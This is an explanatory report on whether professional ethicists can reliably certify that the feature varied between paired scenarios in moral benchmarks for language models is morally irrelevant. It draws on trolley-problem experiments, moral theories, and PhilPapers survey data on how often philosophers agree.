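# How Reliable Is Professional Ethicist Review of Moral Benchmark Items?

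## Moral test items and the role of ethicist reviewers

A moral benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to language models to measure how the models handle moral problems. Each question or scenario, along with any answer key or scoring rule, is a *benchmark item*. Benchmark builders often ask professional ethicists to check the items. The value of this check depends on what the builders ask the ethicists to judge and how well ethicists judge that sort of thing.

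In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. The datasets ranged from eight medical-ethics vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of a single thought experiment. In 52 of the papers (75%), researchers compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of experts or paid online workers. In 28 (41%), they tested consistency, meaning whether a model judges similar scenarios alike and gives the same answer to a repeated question. Some papers did both.

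A reference standard requires a benchmark's builder to choose a right answer for each item. Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most complex moral problems have one, because reasonable people disagree about them. Voting may not help, because different ways of combining votes give different results and the combined judgments may contradict one another. A consistency test needs no answer key. If a model excuses a lie in one description of a case and condemns the same lie in another, the builder can object without knowing whether the lie was justified.

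### How a paired case works

The simplest consistency test is a *paired case*, two versions of a scenario that differ in only one feature, the *varied feature*. Suppose a customer notices that a cashier has handed them $20 too much in change, and a model is asked whether it would be wrong to keep the money. The sign over the shop is red in one version and green in the other. If the model's answer changes with the color of the sign, it has made a mistake, whichever answer is correct.

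Software engineers have long used the same method, called *metamorphic testing*, on programs whose correct output nobody can state in advance. They check whether two outputs are related as expected. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives a simple example for language models: "if you paraphrase the input, the output should stay the same". The article describes about 560,000 tests on three models, mostly on everyday language tasks with no moral content. The models broke the expected relation 18% of the time on average, and up to 80% of the time for some relations.

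van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, applied the method to moral verdicts. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model then edited the posts. Some edits were trivial: a different location, different weather, another time of day, or one extra sentence with no bearing on the dispute. Four other models, all since superseded, judged the originals and the edited versions, and the researchers counted how often the verdict flipped.

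A count of flipped verdicts must be compared with noise, because a language model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore ran each unedited post three times. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of these posts, so noise may account for most of the 7.5% of verdicts that flipped after trivial edits. Retelling the posts from a different point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, which noise does not explain.

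To count against a model, a flip must also be a mistake, and rerunning the items cannot settle whether it is. In a second pair based on the cashier case, the shop is a family business in one version and a branch of a national chain in the other. If a model judges the customer more harshly in the family shop, it has arguably contradicted itself, since the $20 belongs to somebody else in both versions. But one can also argue that the family will feel the loss and the chain will not. If the family's loss does matter, the changed verdict is correct, and a scorer who marks it as an inconsistency penalises the model for a correct answer.

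Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, explicitly require each edit to preserve the morally relevant structure of the scenario, because otherwise a shift in the model's response could reflect a genuine change in the case. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, describe a coherent policy as a mapping from situations to verdicts that stays the same unless the morally relevant features change, and responds when they do. They found that paraphrase alone could move the rate at which a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. They present their method as needing no moral standard or expert baseline. That is true of the verdicts, since they score neither option in their dilemmas as the right one, but somebody still has to decide whether a given rewording leaves every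 relevant feature in place.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it matters. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded 30 moral scenarios slightly but changed their meaning. In one, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him", a difference of one letter. In another, a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves became a person who pays off debts before buying food for their children. The average human rating dropped from 2.56 to −0.32, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose only from 3.7 to 3.81. Simply counting changed answers would have made the model look more reliable than the people.

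Builders who choose their own "irrelevant" material run into the same problem. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories in front of moral questions. They first removed extreme stories, such as a death in the family, because bereavement might excuse someone from their usual duties, but they kept milder ones, such as a story about a foul smell. With unpleasant stories in front, one small model became about 30% less likely on average to choose the rule-following option, even in scenarios with a clearly preferable answer. This result is worrying only if the remaining stories have no bearing on the questions. Deciding which stories met that condition required the kind of moral judgment for which builders turn to reviewers.

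Passing a paired test is weaker evidence than failing one. As Kilov and colleagues point out, a model that gave the same generic answer to everything would look perfectly stable. It would pass both cashier pairs regardless of their content. Builders can guard against this by including pairs in which the verdict should change. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) includes one that contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save one's public face. For pairs like this, a reviewer has to confirm that the varied feature does matter.

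### The jobs reviewers do

"Reviewed by ethicists" can describe several different tasks. Ethicists may write or select the scenarios. For *Discerning What Matters* (2025), an expert in moral philosophy picked the best 12 of 30 candidate scenarios. Ethicists may also supply the answers that builders score a model against, as other philosophers did for the same project. Or they may write scoring criteria, which list the points a good answer should cover. The largest effort of this kind is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, according to MINT Lab's overview of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*.

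Finally, a reviewer may approve the feature that varies between the two versions of a paired case. The reviewer records a *sign-off*, a statement that the difference is morally irrelevant. Kilov and colleagues had two experts read vignettes to which a language model had added supposedly irrelevant details. After 30 vignettes, the experts agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant to the dilemmas. The checking stopped there, although the benchmark has 1,000 cases.

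From here on, this report focuses on sign-off, because a mistaken sign-off reverses the meaning of a result, whereas a model only loses some points it deserved when a scoring criterion is bad. If a reviewer certifies a real moral difference as irrelevant, a model that responds to it scores worse than one that misses it. The reviewer also has to decide what "irrelevant" covers (for example, only the verdict or also the degree of wrongness), and benchmark builders do not always specify this.

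Some benchmark builders do not use ethicist reviewers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses 100 scenarios that came from the experimenter, and it acknowledges that no independent panel of ethicists validated them. It defends this on the grounds that its analysis relies on agreement between verdicts, which requires no correct label for any scenario. This defence is fair with respect to labels, but one group of items varies the people in a scenario by attributes such as race, religion, occupation and criminal history. A criminal record is irrelevant to some moral questions but relevant to others, such as whom to trust with a key. Before a changed verdict on those items can count as a fault, someone must judge that the attribute is irrelevant to the scenario.

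### Reliability and validity

A sign-off can be assessed for *reliability* and *validity*, two terms from measurement theory. Reliability is how far a judgment stays the same across reviewers, occasions and ways of asking. Validity is how far it captures what it is meant to capture. If three ethicists approve the family-shop pair, and approve it again a month later with the two versions in the opposite order, their judgment is reliable. It is valid only if who owns the shop makes no moral difference to keeping the money.

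A moral questionnaire can measure something consistently in a model and still be a poor guide to how the model judges cases. MINT Lab describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered two psychological instruments, one about abstract moral values and one about concrete cases. Within each instrument, the models' answers were about as consistent as people's. But the values a model endorsed explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in its judgments of cases, compared with 17% to 38% for humans.

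Reviewers can likewise agree and all be wrong. They may have read the same books, or share a theory that gives the varied feature no weight. Three ethicists who think of the extra $20 purely as a matter of property rights will approve the family-shop pair, but a fourth who cares about who bears the loss will not. Reviewers may also agree on a narrower question than the one that matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people audit 100 edited posts, and both judged that every post preserved the core moral conflict. But the researchers' edits included lines in which the narrator admits to having reacted this way before. Such a line can affect how much blame the narrator deserves even if it leaves the conflict intact.

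Disagreement between reviewers is easier to interpret than agreement. If a feature is either relevant to a case or not, and two reviewers give opposite answers, at least one of them is mistaken. When reviewers agree, they could still both be mistaken.

Checking validity directly is harder, since nobody has a definitive list of morally irrelevant features to compare against. Test builders in other areas compare test results with outside behaviour that the test should predict. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), for example, compares models' scores on a moral questionnaire with the advice the same models give on dilemmas. It is not obvious what behaviour a judgment of irrelevance should predict. Most of the evidence therefore concerns reliability, and much of it comes from experiments on one family of cases.

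### Switch, Push and Drop

The trolley problem, which goes back to papers by the philosophers Philippa Foot (1967) and Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), is a set of scenarios about killing one person to save five. Three versions are relevant here, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman presented them to philosophers and other academics in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. In all three, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people.

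In *Switch*, you can flip a railway switch to send the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In *Push*, which other authors call *Footbridge*, you can push a hiker with a heavy backpack off a footbridge into the boxcar's path. The hiker dies and the five live. *Drop* is like *Push*, except that you pull a lever to open a trapdoor and the person falls into the boxcar's path without you touching them.

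| Case | Role of the one death | Physical contact |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect of diverting the boxcar | No |
| Push | Means of stopping the boxcar | Yes |
| Drop | Means of stopping the boxcar | No |

Many people accept flipping the switch but reject pushing the hiker. The usual philosophical justification is the *Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The plan in Switch would work just as well if the sidetrack were empty, whereas in Push and Drop the victim's body is needed to stop the boxcar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a stronger version, in which causing a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible, but causing an innocent person's death for the sake of that end is generally prohibited. Many ethicists reject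 both versions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about the weaker, comparative one.

Any two of these scenarios form something like a paired case, and whether the difference between them is irrelevant depends on one's moral theory. An ethicist who counts only lives saved and lost can approve Switch and Drop as morally alike, but one who accepts the Doctrine cannot. Push and Drop differ in physical contact, which the Doctrine does not address, so it gives no reason to judge them differently. Participants still rated Push worse. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the average ratings from philosophers and other academics combined were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. The gap between Push and Drop was as large as the gap between Drop and Switch, where the Doctrine does apply.

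Switch and Push, the most famous pair, differ in both respects, and arguably in more. Sam Rickless, commenting on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), observed that flipping the switch redirects an existing threat, which on some views is closer to allowing harm than to doing it. Schwitzgebel replied that he had tried to isolate the Doctrine from every other factor and found it nearly impossible, because closeness, gruesomeness and the order of the deaths could also sway people. Benchmark builders who promise to vary one feature and hold the rest fixed face the same difficulty, usually with less time for each item.

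Schwitzgebel and Cushman count it as an *equivalence rating* when a participant gives both scenarios in a pair the same score. This is the closest thing in these experiments to a reviewer's sign-off, but it differs because participants scored the scenarios one at a time. A participant could give both scenarios a 4 for unrelated reasons, without considering whether the difference between them matters.

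## What a reviewer certifies by calling a feature irrelevant

Suppose a benchmark builder shows an ethicist the family-shop pair, in which a customer has received $20 too much in change from either a family business or a branch of a national chain. Next to it is a box labelled "The varied feature is morally irrelevant." An ethicist who ticks the box could mean any of these claims:

- Whether a family or a chain owns a shop never matters morally, in any scenario.
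- It does not matter in this scenario.
- It matters a little here, but not enough to change the verdict.
- It matters to how much blame the customer deserves, or to what the act shows about their character, but not to what they should do.
- It is irrelevant on the moral theory that the ethicist accepts.
- It is irrelevant on every moral theory worth taking seriously.

A builder who sees only the tick cannot tell which claim the ethicist meant, and ethicists of different schools would accept different ones.

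### The family shop under three moral theories

An act consequentialist judges each act by its results. A family is more likely to feel the loss of $20 than a chain with thousands of shareholders, so keeping the money does more harm at the family shop. If the customer is poor enough, keeping the chain's money might do more good than harm, which would make it the right choice. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (1992) also describes rule consequentialism, on which the correct moral rules are those that would lead to the best results overall. A rule of always returning other people's money probably works better than one that invites customers to estimate what each shop can afford, so a rule consequentialist may treat the two shops alike.

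The University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* explains that, for Immanuel Kant, outcomes are morally irrelevant and what counts is whether an act rests on principles that align with duty. Kant's test is whether everyone could act on the same principle. He applied it to a case much like the cashier's, in a passage that a student quotes in the forum thread *Help me understand Kant*. A man holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Kant asks whether everyone could deny a deposit that nobody can prove, and answers that such a law would destroy itself because nobody would then make deposits. His argument does not depend on how rich the owner was. In his 1793 essay *On the Common Saying*, Kant adds that people working out their duty must set aside happiness and every other end. A Kantian can therefore call the shop's ownership irrelevant to whether the customer may keep the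 money.

A virtue ethicist asks what a person of good character would do and what an act reveals about whoever does it. An honest customer returns the money in both shops. But a customer who keeps it, knowing the family will feel the loss, is callous as well as dishonest.

The table shows which of the six claims each ethicist would accept. The consequentialist here is one who judges act by act.

| Claim about who owns the shop | Consequentialist | Kantian | Virtue ethicist |
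|---|---|---|---|
| Never matters | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Does not matter in this scenario | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Matters a little, but not enough to change the verdict | Depends on the customer's need | Rejects | Accepts |
| Matters only to blame or character | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Irrelevant on the ethicist's own theory | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Irrelevant on every serious theory | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

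Ownership sometimes matters. For example, someone deciding which of two flooded shops to help has a reason to ask which owner can pay for the repairs. Kantians can agree, since they recognise a duty to help others.

The Kantian and the virtue ethicist might both tick the builder's box, yet the table contains no claim that both accept. They do agree that keeping the money is wrong in both versions. That agreement is enough to score a model that can answer only "wrong" or "not wrong", but not one that rates the act on a seven-point scale, as the participants did in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments. The virtue ethicist could reasonably rate the act one point worse in the family shop, and a scorer who treated that gap as an inconsistency would penalise a model for agreeing with her.

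The same problem arises when a benchmark asks about blame. Users of the Reddit forum that supplied van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts decide who was at fault in a conflict. A reviewer who judges a feature irrelevant to what someone should do has not certified that it is irrelevant to who was at fault.

An approval based on the reviewer's own theory depends on that theory, so the Kantian's approval means only that a changed verdict is a mistake if Kantian ethics is correct. A consistently consequentialist model could fail the pair without contradicting itself. Requiring the feature to be irrelevant on every serious theory would remove this condition, but someone would have to decide which theories are serious. Even a panel with one member from each school could miss some views because, as Kagan points out, two people can accept the same foundational theory and still disagree about which factors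 it makes relevant. Two rule consequentialists, for instance, could disagree about whether the best rule makes an exception for small businesses.

### Why irrelevance is harder to certify than relevance

Philosophers disagree about what consistency demands of someone who judges two similar cases differently. Jonathan Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists several positions. One requires a general principle that separates the cases, another requires only a reason, and a third might accept a difference that the judge cannot name. But all sides agree that there must be some relevant difference. A reviewer who approves a pair denies that one exists. If the reviewer is right, a changed verdict is a mistake on any of these views.

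One good reason why a feature matters is enough to show that the reviewer is wrong. Suppose three ethicists approve the family-shop pair, but a fourth points out that a chain may discipline a cashier whose till comes up short, while in a family shop the cashier may well be the owner. If the fourth ethicist is right, ownership does matter, even though the other three missed it. The risk to the cashier also makes keeping the money worse at the chain, which is the opposite of the effect of the family's loss.

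A reviewer who certifies that a feature is relevant needs to find one reason why it matters and check that the reason is sound. Certifying that a feature is irrelevant requires knowing that no such reason exists, and usually the reviewer's only evidence is having looked and not found one.

The strength of that evidence depends on where the reviewer looked. Kagan sorts the plausible morally relevant factors into four groups: the overall goodness of results, general constraints such as the prohibition on harming people, special obligations to particular people, and options, which are permissions to do less than the best. A reviewer could use these groups as a checklist. The color of the shop's sign falls under none of them, which is a better reason for approval than failing to think of an objection. The two cases in the family-shop pair may differ in results, because the loss may hurt the family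 more. They may also differ in special obligations, if the family has given the customer credit in hard times. A pair that passes the whole checklist could still contain a relevant difference, because philosophers dispute what belongs on the list and where each factor begins and ends.

Kagan also distinguishes factors with genuine relevance from those with derivative significance. Ownership of the shop is probably derivative. If it matters, it does so because it indicates something else, such as how much the loss hurts. A builder can try to break the connection by adding that the family is wealthy and that neither shop punishes cashiers for mistakes. Each addition removes one reason for judging the versions differently, but reasons the builder has not thought of may remain.

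### Why approval of one pair does not cover the next

Checking every pair is expensive, so a builder may be tempted to treat one approval as covering a feature wherever it occurs. Moral philosophers have often made a similar inference. In 1975, James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bathtub. Jones finds the boy already unconscious under water and lets him drown. The cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and Smith's behavior seems no worse than Jones's. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and applied this to euthanasia. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) calls this style of argument both pervasive and controversial.

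Kagan (1988) argued in *The additive fallacy* that such inferences depend on a hidden assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes it as the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features. If so, a feature that makes no difference in one well-matched pair contributes nothing, and so makes no difference anywhere. But Kagan asked why the contributions should add up rather than multiply or combine in some other way.

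A toy version of the cashier case shows why this matters. Let *L* be the loss to the shop's owner, and let *k* be 1 if the customer notices the extra money and 0 if not. Suppose that

blame = *L* × *k*.

A customer who never notices the money has *k* = 0 and is blameless in both shops. A builder who tested only that pair would conclude that ownership doesn't affect blame. For a customer who notices, *k* = 1 and blame equals the loss, so blame differs between the two shops. Real blame is not this simple, but it plausibly does depend on what the customer knew. If so, a feature can make no difference to blame in one pair of cases but change it in another.

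Kagan also objects that killing can seem far worse than letting die in a pair matched as closely as Rachels'. If one pair could settle the general question, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction. Hill constructs such pairs in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* but draws a different lesson. He thinks at least one of the conflicting intuitions must be mistaken, so each side has to explain why the other side's cases are misleading. If Hill is right, killing may have the same relevance in every case, but a builder still could not tell from a single pair whether the reviewer's intuition about it was mistaken.

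*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that applies a single judgment of irrelevance to 218 pairs of scenarios, testing whether models prefer inaction regardless of its results. In one version of a pair, a friend will euthanise a badly injured deer only if you tell them to; in the other, they will do it unless you stop them. A model that answers "no" both times neither gives the order nor stops the friend, so the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. Eight models, none of them a frontier system, answered this way in 6% to 55% of the pairs.

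Whether two "no" answers are a mistake depends on the case. According to the encyclopedia's entry on doing and allowing harm, consequentialists see no moral difference between the two, while almost all of their opponents do. Someone who thinks that causing a death needs a stronger justification than allowing one could refuse to give the order and also leave the friend alone. Lee and colleagues also describe a model whose answers are much harder to defend. It would let an operation go ahead if it were already scheduled but would not arrange it otherwise, even though the patient's condition and risks are the same.

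To choose their scenarios, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as an adherent of each of five moral theories, including Kantian deontology. They kept only scenarios in which at least two of these personas steadily favoured opposite outcomes. They reasoned that a persona applying its theory consistently should prefer the same outcome in both versions of a scenario, so they excluded answers of "no" to both when identifying conflicts between theories. This builds into the test the assumption that the distinction between doing and allowing is irrelevant, which some of the theories' adherents would dispute.

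### Dancy's holism and the generalist's reply

According to Dancy's *holism of reasons*, a fact that supports an act in one situation can be neutral in a second and count against the act in a third. An act's illegality normally counts against it, but can count in its favor when the aim is to protest against a bad law. Considerateness normally makes an act better, but it does not improve the act of wiping a torturer's brow while he works. On this view, a reviewer who finds ownership irrelevant to keeping the change cannot be certain from that finding whether it is relevant to haggling or shoplifting. Dancy allows that earlier cases can suggest what to look for, but the reviewer still has to examine each new case.

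Other professional ethicists are generalists, who hold that moral thought depends on principles. One of their replies is to write the exceptions into the principle, so that a promise is a reason to act unless someone extracted it by force or the promised act is immoral. Another is that some basic reasons never vary and the variable ones derive from them. For example, a person's expectation that you will visit may give you a reason to go only because you promised.

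Generalists also deny that holism rules out principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), they argue that reasons can vary with context in a regular way that one could write down. Kant arguably held such a view. On that reading, the fact that an act would make someone happier counts in its favor when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

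Dancy objects that the list of exceptions has no obvious end. But even if the generalists are right, a reviewer's approval applies to other pairs only if the principle behind it covers them, and a tick does not record that principle. Suppose the reviewer writes, "Ownership is irrelevant because the money belongs to someone else in both versions." A benchmark builder could extend this to a pair about a lost wallet, but not to a pair about which shop deserves a donation. Someone would still have to check that each new pair falls under the principle.

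Certifying a whole category of features as irrelevant, as with the demographic attributes in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, is even riskier. A customer's age matters to whether a shopkeeper should sell them whisky, but not to whether the shopkeeper should give them the correct change. A generalist and a holist would explain this difference in different ways, but neither would certify age as irrelevant in every scenario.

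### What should matter and what does

Whether a feature *should* affect a moral judgment is a normative question, independent of the psychological question of whether it *does* affect people's judgments. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Hardly anyone would conclude that the duty to help a stranger depends on the smell of baking. Features like these suit a paired test because they should not affect moral judgments but might.

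Instructions for building items can blur the two claims. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the model editing their Reddit posts to change one "morally irrelevant detail", such as the weather, and not to change "any details that could affect moral judgment". They presumably meant details that ought to affect it. But the literal wording covers any detail that might sway a judge, so it rules out every edit that could expose a bias.

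The same mistake can lead reviewers to reject a good pair because people would react differently to the two versions, even though the builder wants to test whether the model does so. It can also lead them to approve a bad pair because both versions feel the same. Many people, for example, would judge the two shops alike only because they had not thought about who bears the loss. Introspection is a doubtful guide anyway, because experiments have found that features philosophers consider irrelevant can still affect their judgments.

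### Agreement on a verdict and agreement on reasons

Two reviewers can approve the same pair for different reasons. A Kantian may think the customer must return the money in both shops because it is not theirs. A consequentialist may agree because the cashier in each shop would have to make up the shortfall. If the builder then adds a line saying that both shops write off small errors, the Kantian's verdict stays the same but the consequentialist's may change. Such differences are probably common, since human annotators in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) agreed far more on verdicts than on principles.

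Models can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. A model's explanation might be that the customer should return the money to the family because the family needs it, and to the chain because the chain has cameras. The model would pass the pair, but a reviewer who approved the pair has not endorsed that explanation. Conversely, a model that mentions the family's hardship but gives the same verdict in both versions makes no error by the virtue ethicist's standards.

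Separating verdicts from reasons takes deliberate design. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on advice from AI, needed dilemmas in which two opposing values each clearly favored a different option, and replies that made clear both the recommended option and the value behind it. The study identified the values from what experts had written about each dilemma in MoReBench. In 113 of 200 cases, the experts had described a tension "between X and Y", such as obligations to housemates and obligations to work. When a reviewer only ticks a box, there is no comparable record of what they thought was at stake.

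### Three ways to word the review question

A reviewer who answers "yes" to "Is the difference between the two versions morally irrelevant?" certifies only that they accept some claim of irrelevance. The Kantian and the virtue ethicist could both answer "yes" for the family-shop pair while disagreeing about whether ownership matters at all.

The wording *"Should the answer to 'Is it wrong to keep the money?' be the same in both versions?"* ties the reviewer's approval to the question the model will face. A reviewer who answers "yes" certifies that, in their own view, a changed verdict would be a mistake. They do not certify that a changed rating would be a mistake, or that a model is wrong to mention the family's loss. The Kantian and the virtue ethicist can both say "yes" and mean the same thing, but a consequentialist thinking of a poor customer may say "no".

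A reviewer could be asked, *"On every moral view you take seriously, including those you reject, should the answer to that question stay the same across the two versions?"* A reviewer who says "yes" certifies that they know of no serious view on which the verdict should change. The pair with the red and green signs would pass, but the family-shop pair would not, because even the Kantian knows how a consequentialist could defend a different answer. If the reviewer says "yes", a builder can count a changed verdict as a mistake without first choosing a moral theory for the model. The approval covers only this pair and this question, and its reliability depends on how well the reviewer understands the views they reject.

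## Surveys of agreement among professional philosophers

A benchmark builder who has one ethicist's approval for an item needs to know whether another ethicist would have approved it too. The best-known evidence on how much philosophers agree comes from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, which surveyed the profession in 2009 and 2020. The surveys asked about moral theories and famous cases, not benchmark items, so they are only indirect evidence of whether ethicists would approve the same items.

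### Who answered and how

In October 2020, PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to take its survey. About four-fifths held permanent or tenure-track posts in six mainly English-speaking countries, and the rest worked elsewhere but had published in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and 80% placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English-speaking universities.

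PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists 40 main questions that went to everyone, including Switch and Footbridge (also called Push). Another 60 questions, including those on abortion and capital punishment, each went to one-sixth of participants. Participants could volunteer to answer more, and about half completed all 100.

The questions were short, and the one on Switch described the case in a few words and asked "what ought one do?" Respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it. The published percentages combine the two, so a philosopher who is certain that one should flip the switch counts the same as a philosopher who slightly prefers flipping it. Respondents could also endorse several answers, write their own, or say they were undecided, that the question was too unclear, or that there was no fact of the matter. The percentages leave out anyone who skipped a question or did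 not know the topic well enough to answer.

The survey's respondents were not a random sample of those invited. The share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was about one and a half times as large among respondents as among those invited. Specialists in value theory, which includes ethics, were slightly under-represented, and women more so. When PhilPapers reweighted the answers by gender and specialisation, the share in favor of flipping the switch fell by about three points. Few other results changed more.

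The people who volunteered for extra questions included a higher share of men and of analytic philosophers than respondents overall. This made little difference to the results on abortion and capital punishment, but it had more effect on the question dividing generalists from particularists such as Dancy, who deny that morality depends on principles. Generalism led by 18 points among everyone who saw that question, but by only 13 among those who received it as part of their compulsory set.

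Reweighting cannot correct for traits of nonrespondents that PhilPapers had no data on, such as their religion. Philosophers who believe in God were much less likely to call abortion permissible (a correlation of −0.65). If believers were more or less likely than others to take the survey, the abortion figure is off by an unknown amount.

### Theories and principles

In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 37.0% of respondents accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, 32.1% toward deontology and 30.6% toward consequentialism. Deontology is the family of theories, including Kant's, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Some respondents chose more than one theory. The shares who chose only one were 25.0% for virtue ethics, 19.7% for deontology and 21.4% for consequentialism.

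Two philosophers picked at random from those who endorsed exactly one theory would have about a 34% chance of endorsing the same one, close to the 33% expected if three theories were equally popular. So if a reviewer's sign-off means "irrelevant on my own theory", a second reviewer's sign-off would usually mean something different. Even two reviewers with the same label might differ, because the survey did not separate act and rule consequentialists, who can disagree about the family-shop pair.

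The figures are more useful to a benchmark builder who asks reviewers to consider every moral view they take seriously. Each of the three theories attracts at least 30% of the profession, so a reviewer would need a good reason to leave one out. But the PhilPapers survey is a poor guide to which other views to include, because it had no questions from non-Western traditions. Confucian ethics, for example, gives family relationships a central role, so a feature that looks irrelevant under all three Western theories might matter to a Confucian.

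On moral principles, 54.6% accepted or leaned toward generalism and 33.7% toward particularism. A benchmark builder who extended one approval to a whole group of pairs could expect many of the particularists to object. However, the survey gave only the names of the two positions, and about 15% of those who saw the question skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with the issue.

### Verdicts on cases

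Philosophers agree more about some cases than about theories. On Switch, 63.4% said that one ought to flip the switch and 13.3% said that one ought not to. On Footbridge, 22.0% favored pushing and 56.0% opposed it. To turn such shares into a chance of agreement, consider only the philosophers who picked a side, and let *p* be the share of them who chose one of the two answers. Two philosophers agree if both chose that answer or both chose the other, so the chance that a random pair agrees is

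*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

For Switch, *p* = 63.4 / (63.4 + 13.3) ≈ 0.827, and the chance of agreement is 0.683 + 0.030, or about 71%. The table shows the same calculation for other questions.

| Question | More popular answer | Less popular answer | Chance that two who picked a side agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible, 81.7% | Impermissible, 13.1% | 76% |
| Switch | Switch, 63.4% | Don't switch, 13.3% | 71% |
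| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75.1% | Permissible, 17.7% | 69% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible, 64.2% | Impermissible, 19.5% | 64% |
| Footbridge | Don't push, 56.0% | Push, 22.0% | 60% |
| Moral principles | Generalism, 54.6% | Particularism, 33.7% | 53% |

The formula never gives less than 50%, which is the result when opinion splits evenly. Agreement of 60% on Footbridge is therefore only 10 percentage points above that minimum. When PhilPapers reweighted the shares to correct for the biases it could measure, the chance of agreement was still about 71% for Switch and 60% for Footbridge.

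The calculation assumes that a builder draws both reviewers at random. But a builder may recruit two colleagues from one department, or a professor and a former student, who are likely to agree more often than strangers. Age can matter too, since younger philosophers were more likely to accept veganism (the correlation with year of birth was 0.27).

The calculation also ignores everyone who did not pick a side. If they are included, two random philosophers would give the same verdict on Switch 42% of the time and opposite verdicts 17% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, at least one of them would take neither side. On this question, PhilPapers reports that 7.7% were undecided, 6.2% thought there was no fact of the matter and 5.1% found the question too unclear to answer. Another 63 respondents had an alternative view, and the most common word in their answers was "permissible". Those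 who used it presumably thought that one may flip the switch but need not, which was not one of the answers on offer. On Footbridge, the most common word in the alternative answers was "jump". A review form with only "yes" and "no" boxes would not record such answers.

Agreement also depends on how finely a question divides the options. PhilPapers asked whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products, such as eggs and milk. Opinion split three ways: 48.0% accepted or leaned toward allowing both, 26.5% toward allowing only animal products and 18.4% toward allowing neither. Among those who chose exactly one of these positions, two random philosophers would choose the same one 40% of the time. They would agree 50% of the time on whether eating meat is permissible and 69% of the time on whether eating animal products is. A benchmark builder could get quite different agreement figures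 from the same people by changing which answers count as the same.

None of these percentages estimates how often ethicists would agree about an ordinary benchmark item. PhilPapers looked for questions that at least half of the profession would know, and philosophical questions usually become well known because philosophers dispute them. Such a survey would not include a pair testing whether the color of a shop's sign affects the duty to return $20, though agreement on that pair might be close to 100%. Agreement on the family-shop pair is harder to predict, because the pair concerns a point on which moral theories disagree, but most ethicists would condemn the minor wrong in both versions.

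Philosophers who disagree about theories can still agree about cases, because a philosopher's theory only loosely predicts their verdicts. Consequentialism seems to recommend pushing the man in Footbridge, since five people would live and one would die. But in PhilPapers' comparison of the two questions, only 230 of the 482 consequentialists (48%) favored pushing, compared with 115 of the 845 other philosophers (14%). Some of the remaining consequentialists may be rule consequentialists who accept a rule against killing, and others were undecided. So a builder who knows only that a reviewer is a consequentialist cannot predict the reviewer's verdict on Footbridge.

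### Switch and Footbridge as a pair

An ethicist's sign-off is a judgment about whether two cases deserve the same verdict, and agreement on each case separately can mislead readers about that. The PhilPapers results show which pairs of answers 1,401 philosophers gave to the two trolley cases.

| | Favors pushing | Does not favor pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Favors switching | 370 (26%) | 690 (49%) |
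| Does not favor switching | 7 (0.5%) | 334 (24%) |

These philosophers were split about evenly between giving the two cases the same verdict and giving them different verdicts. The split is approximate because the "does not favor" groups appear to include undecided respondents.

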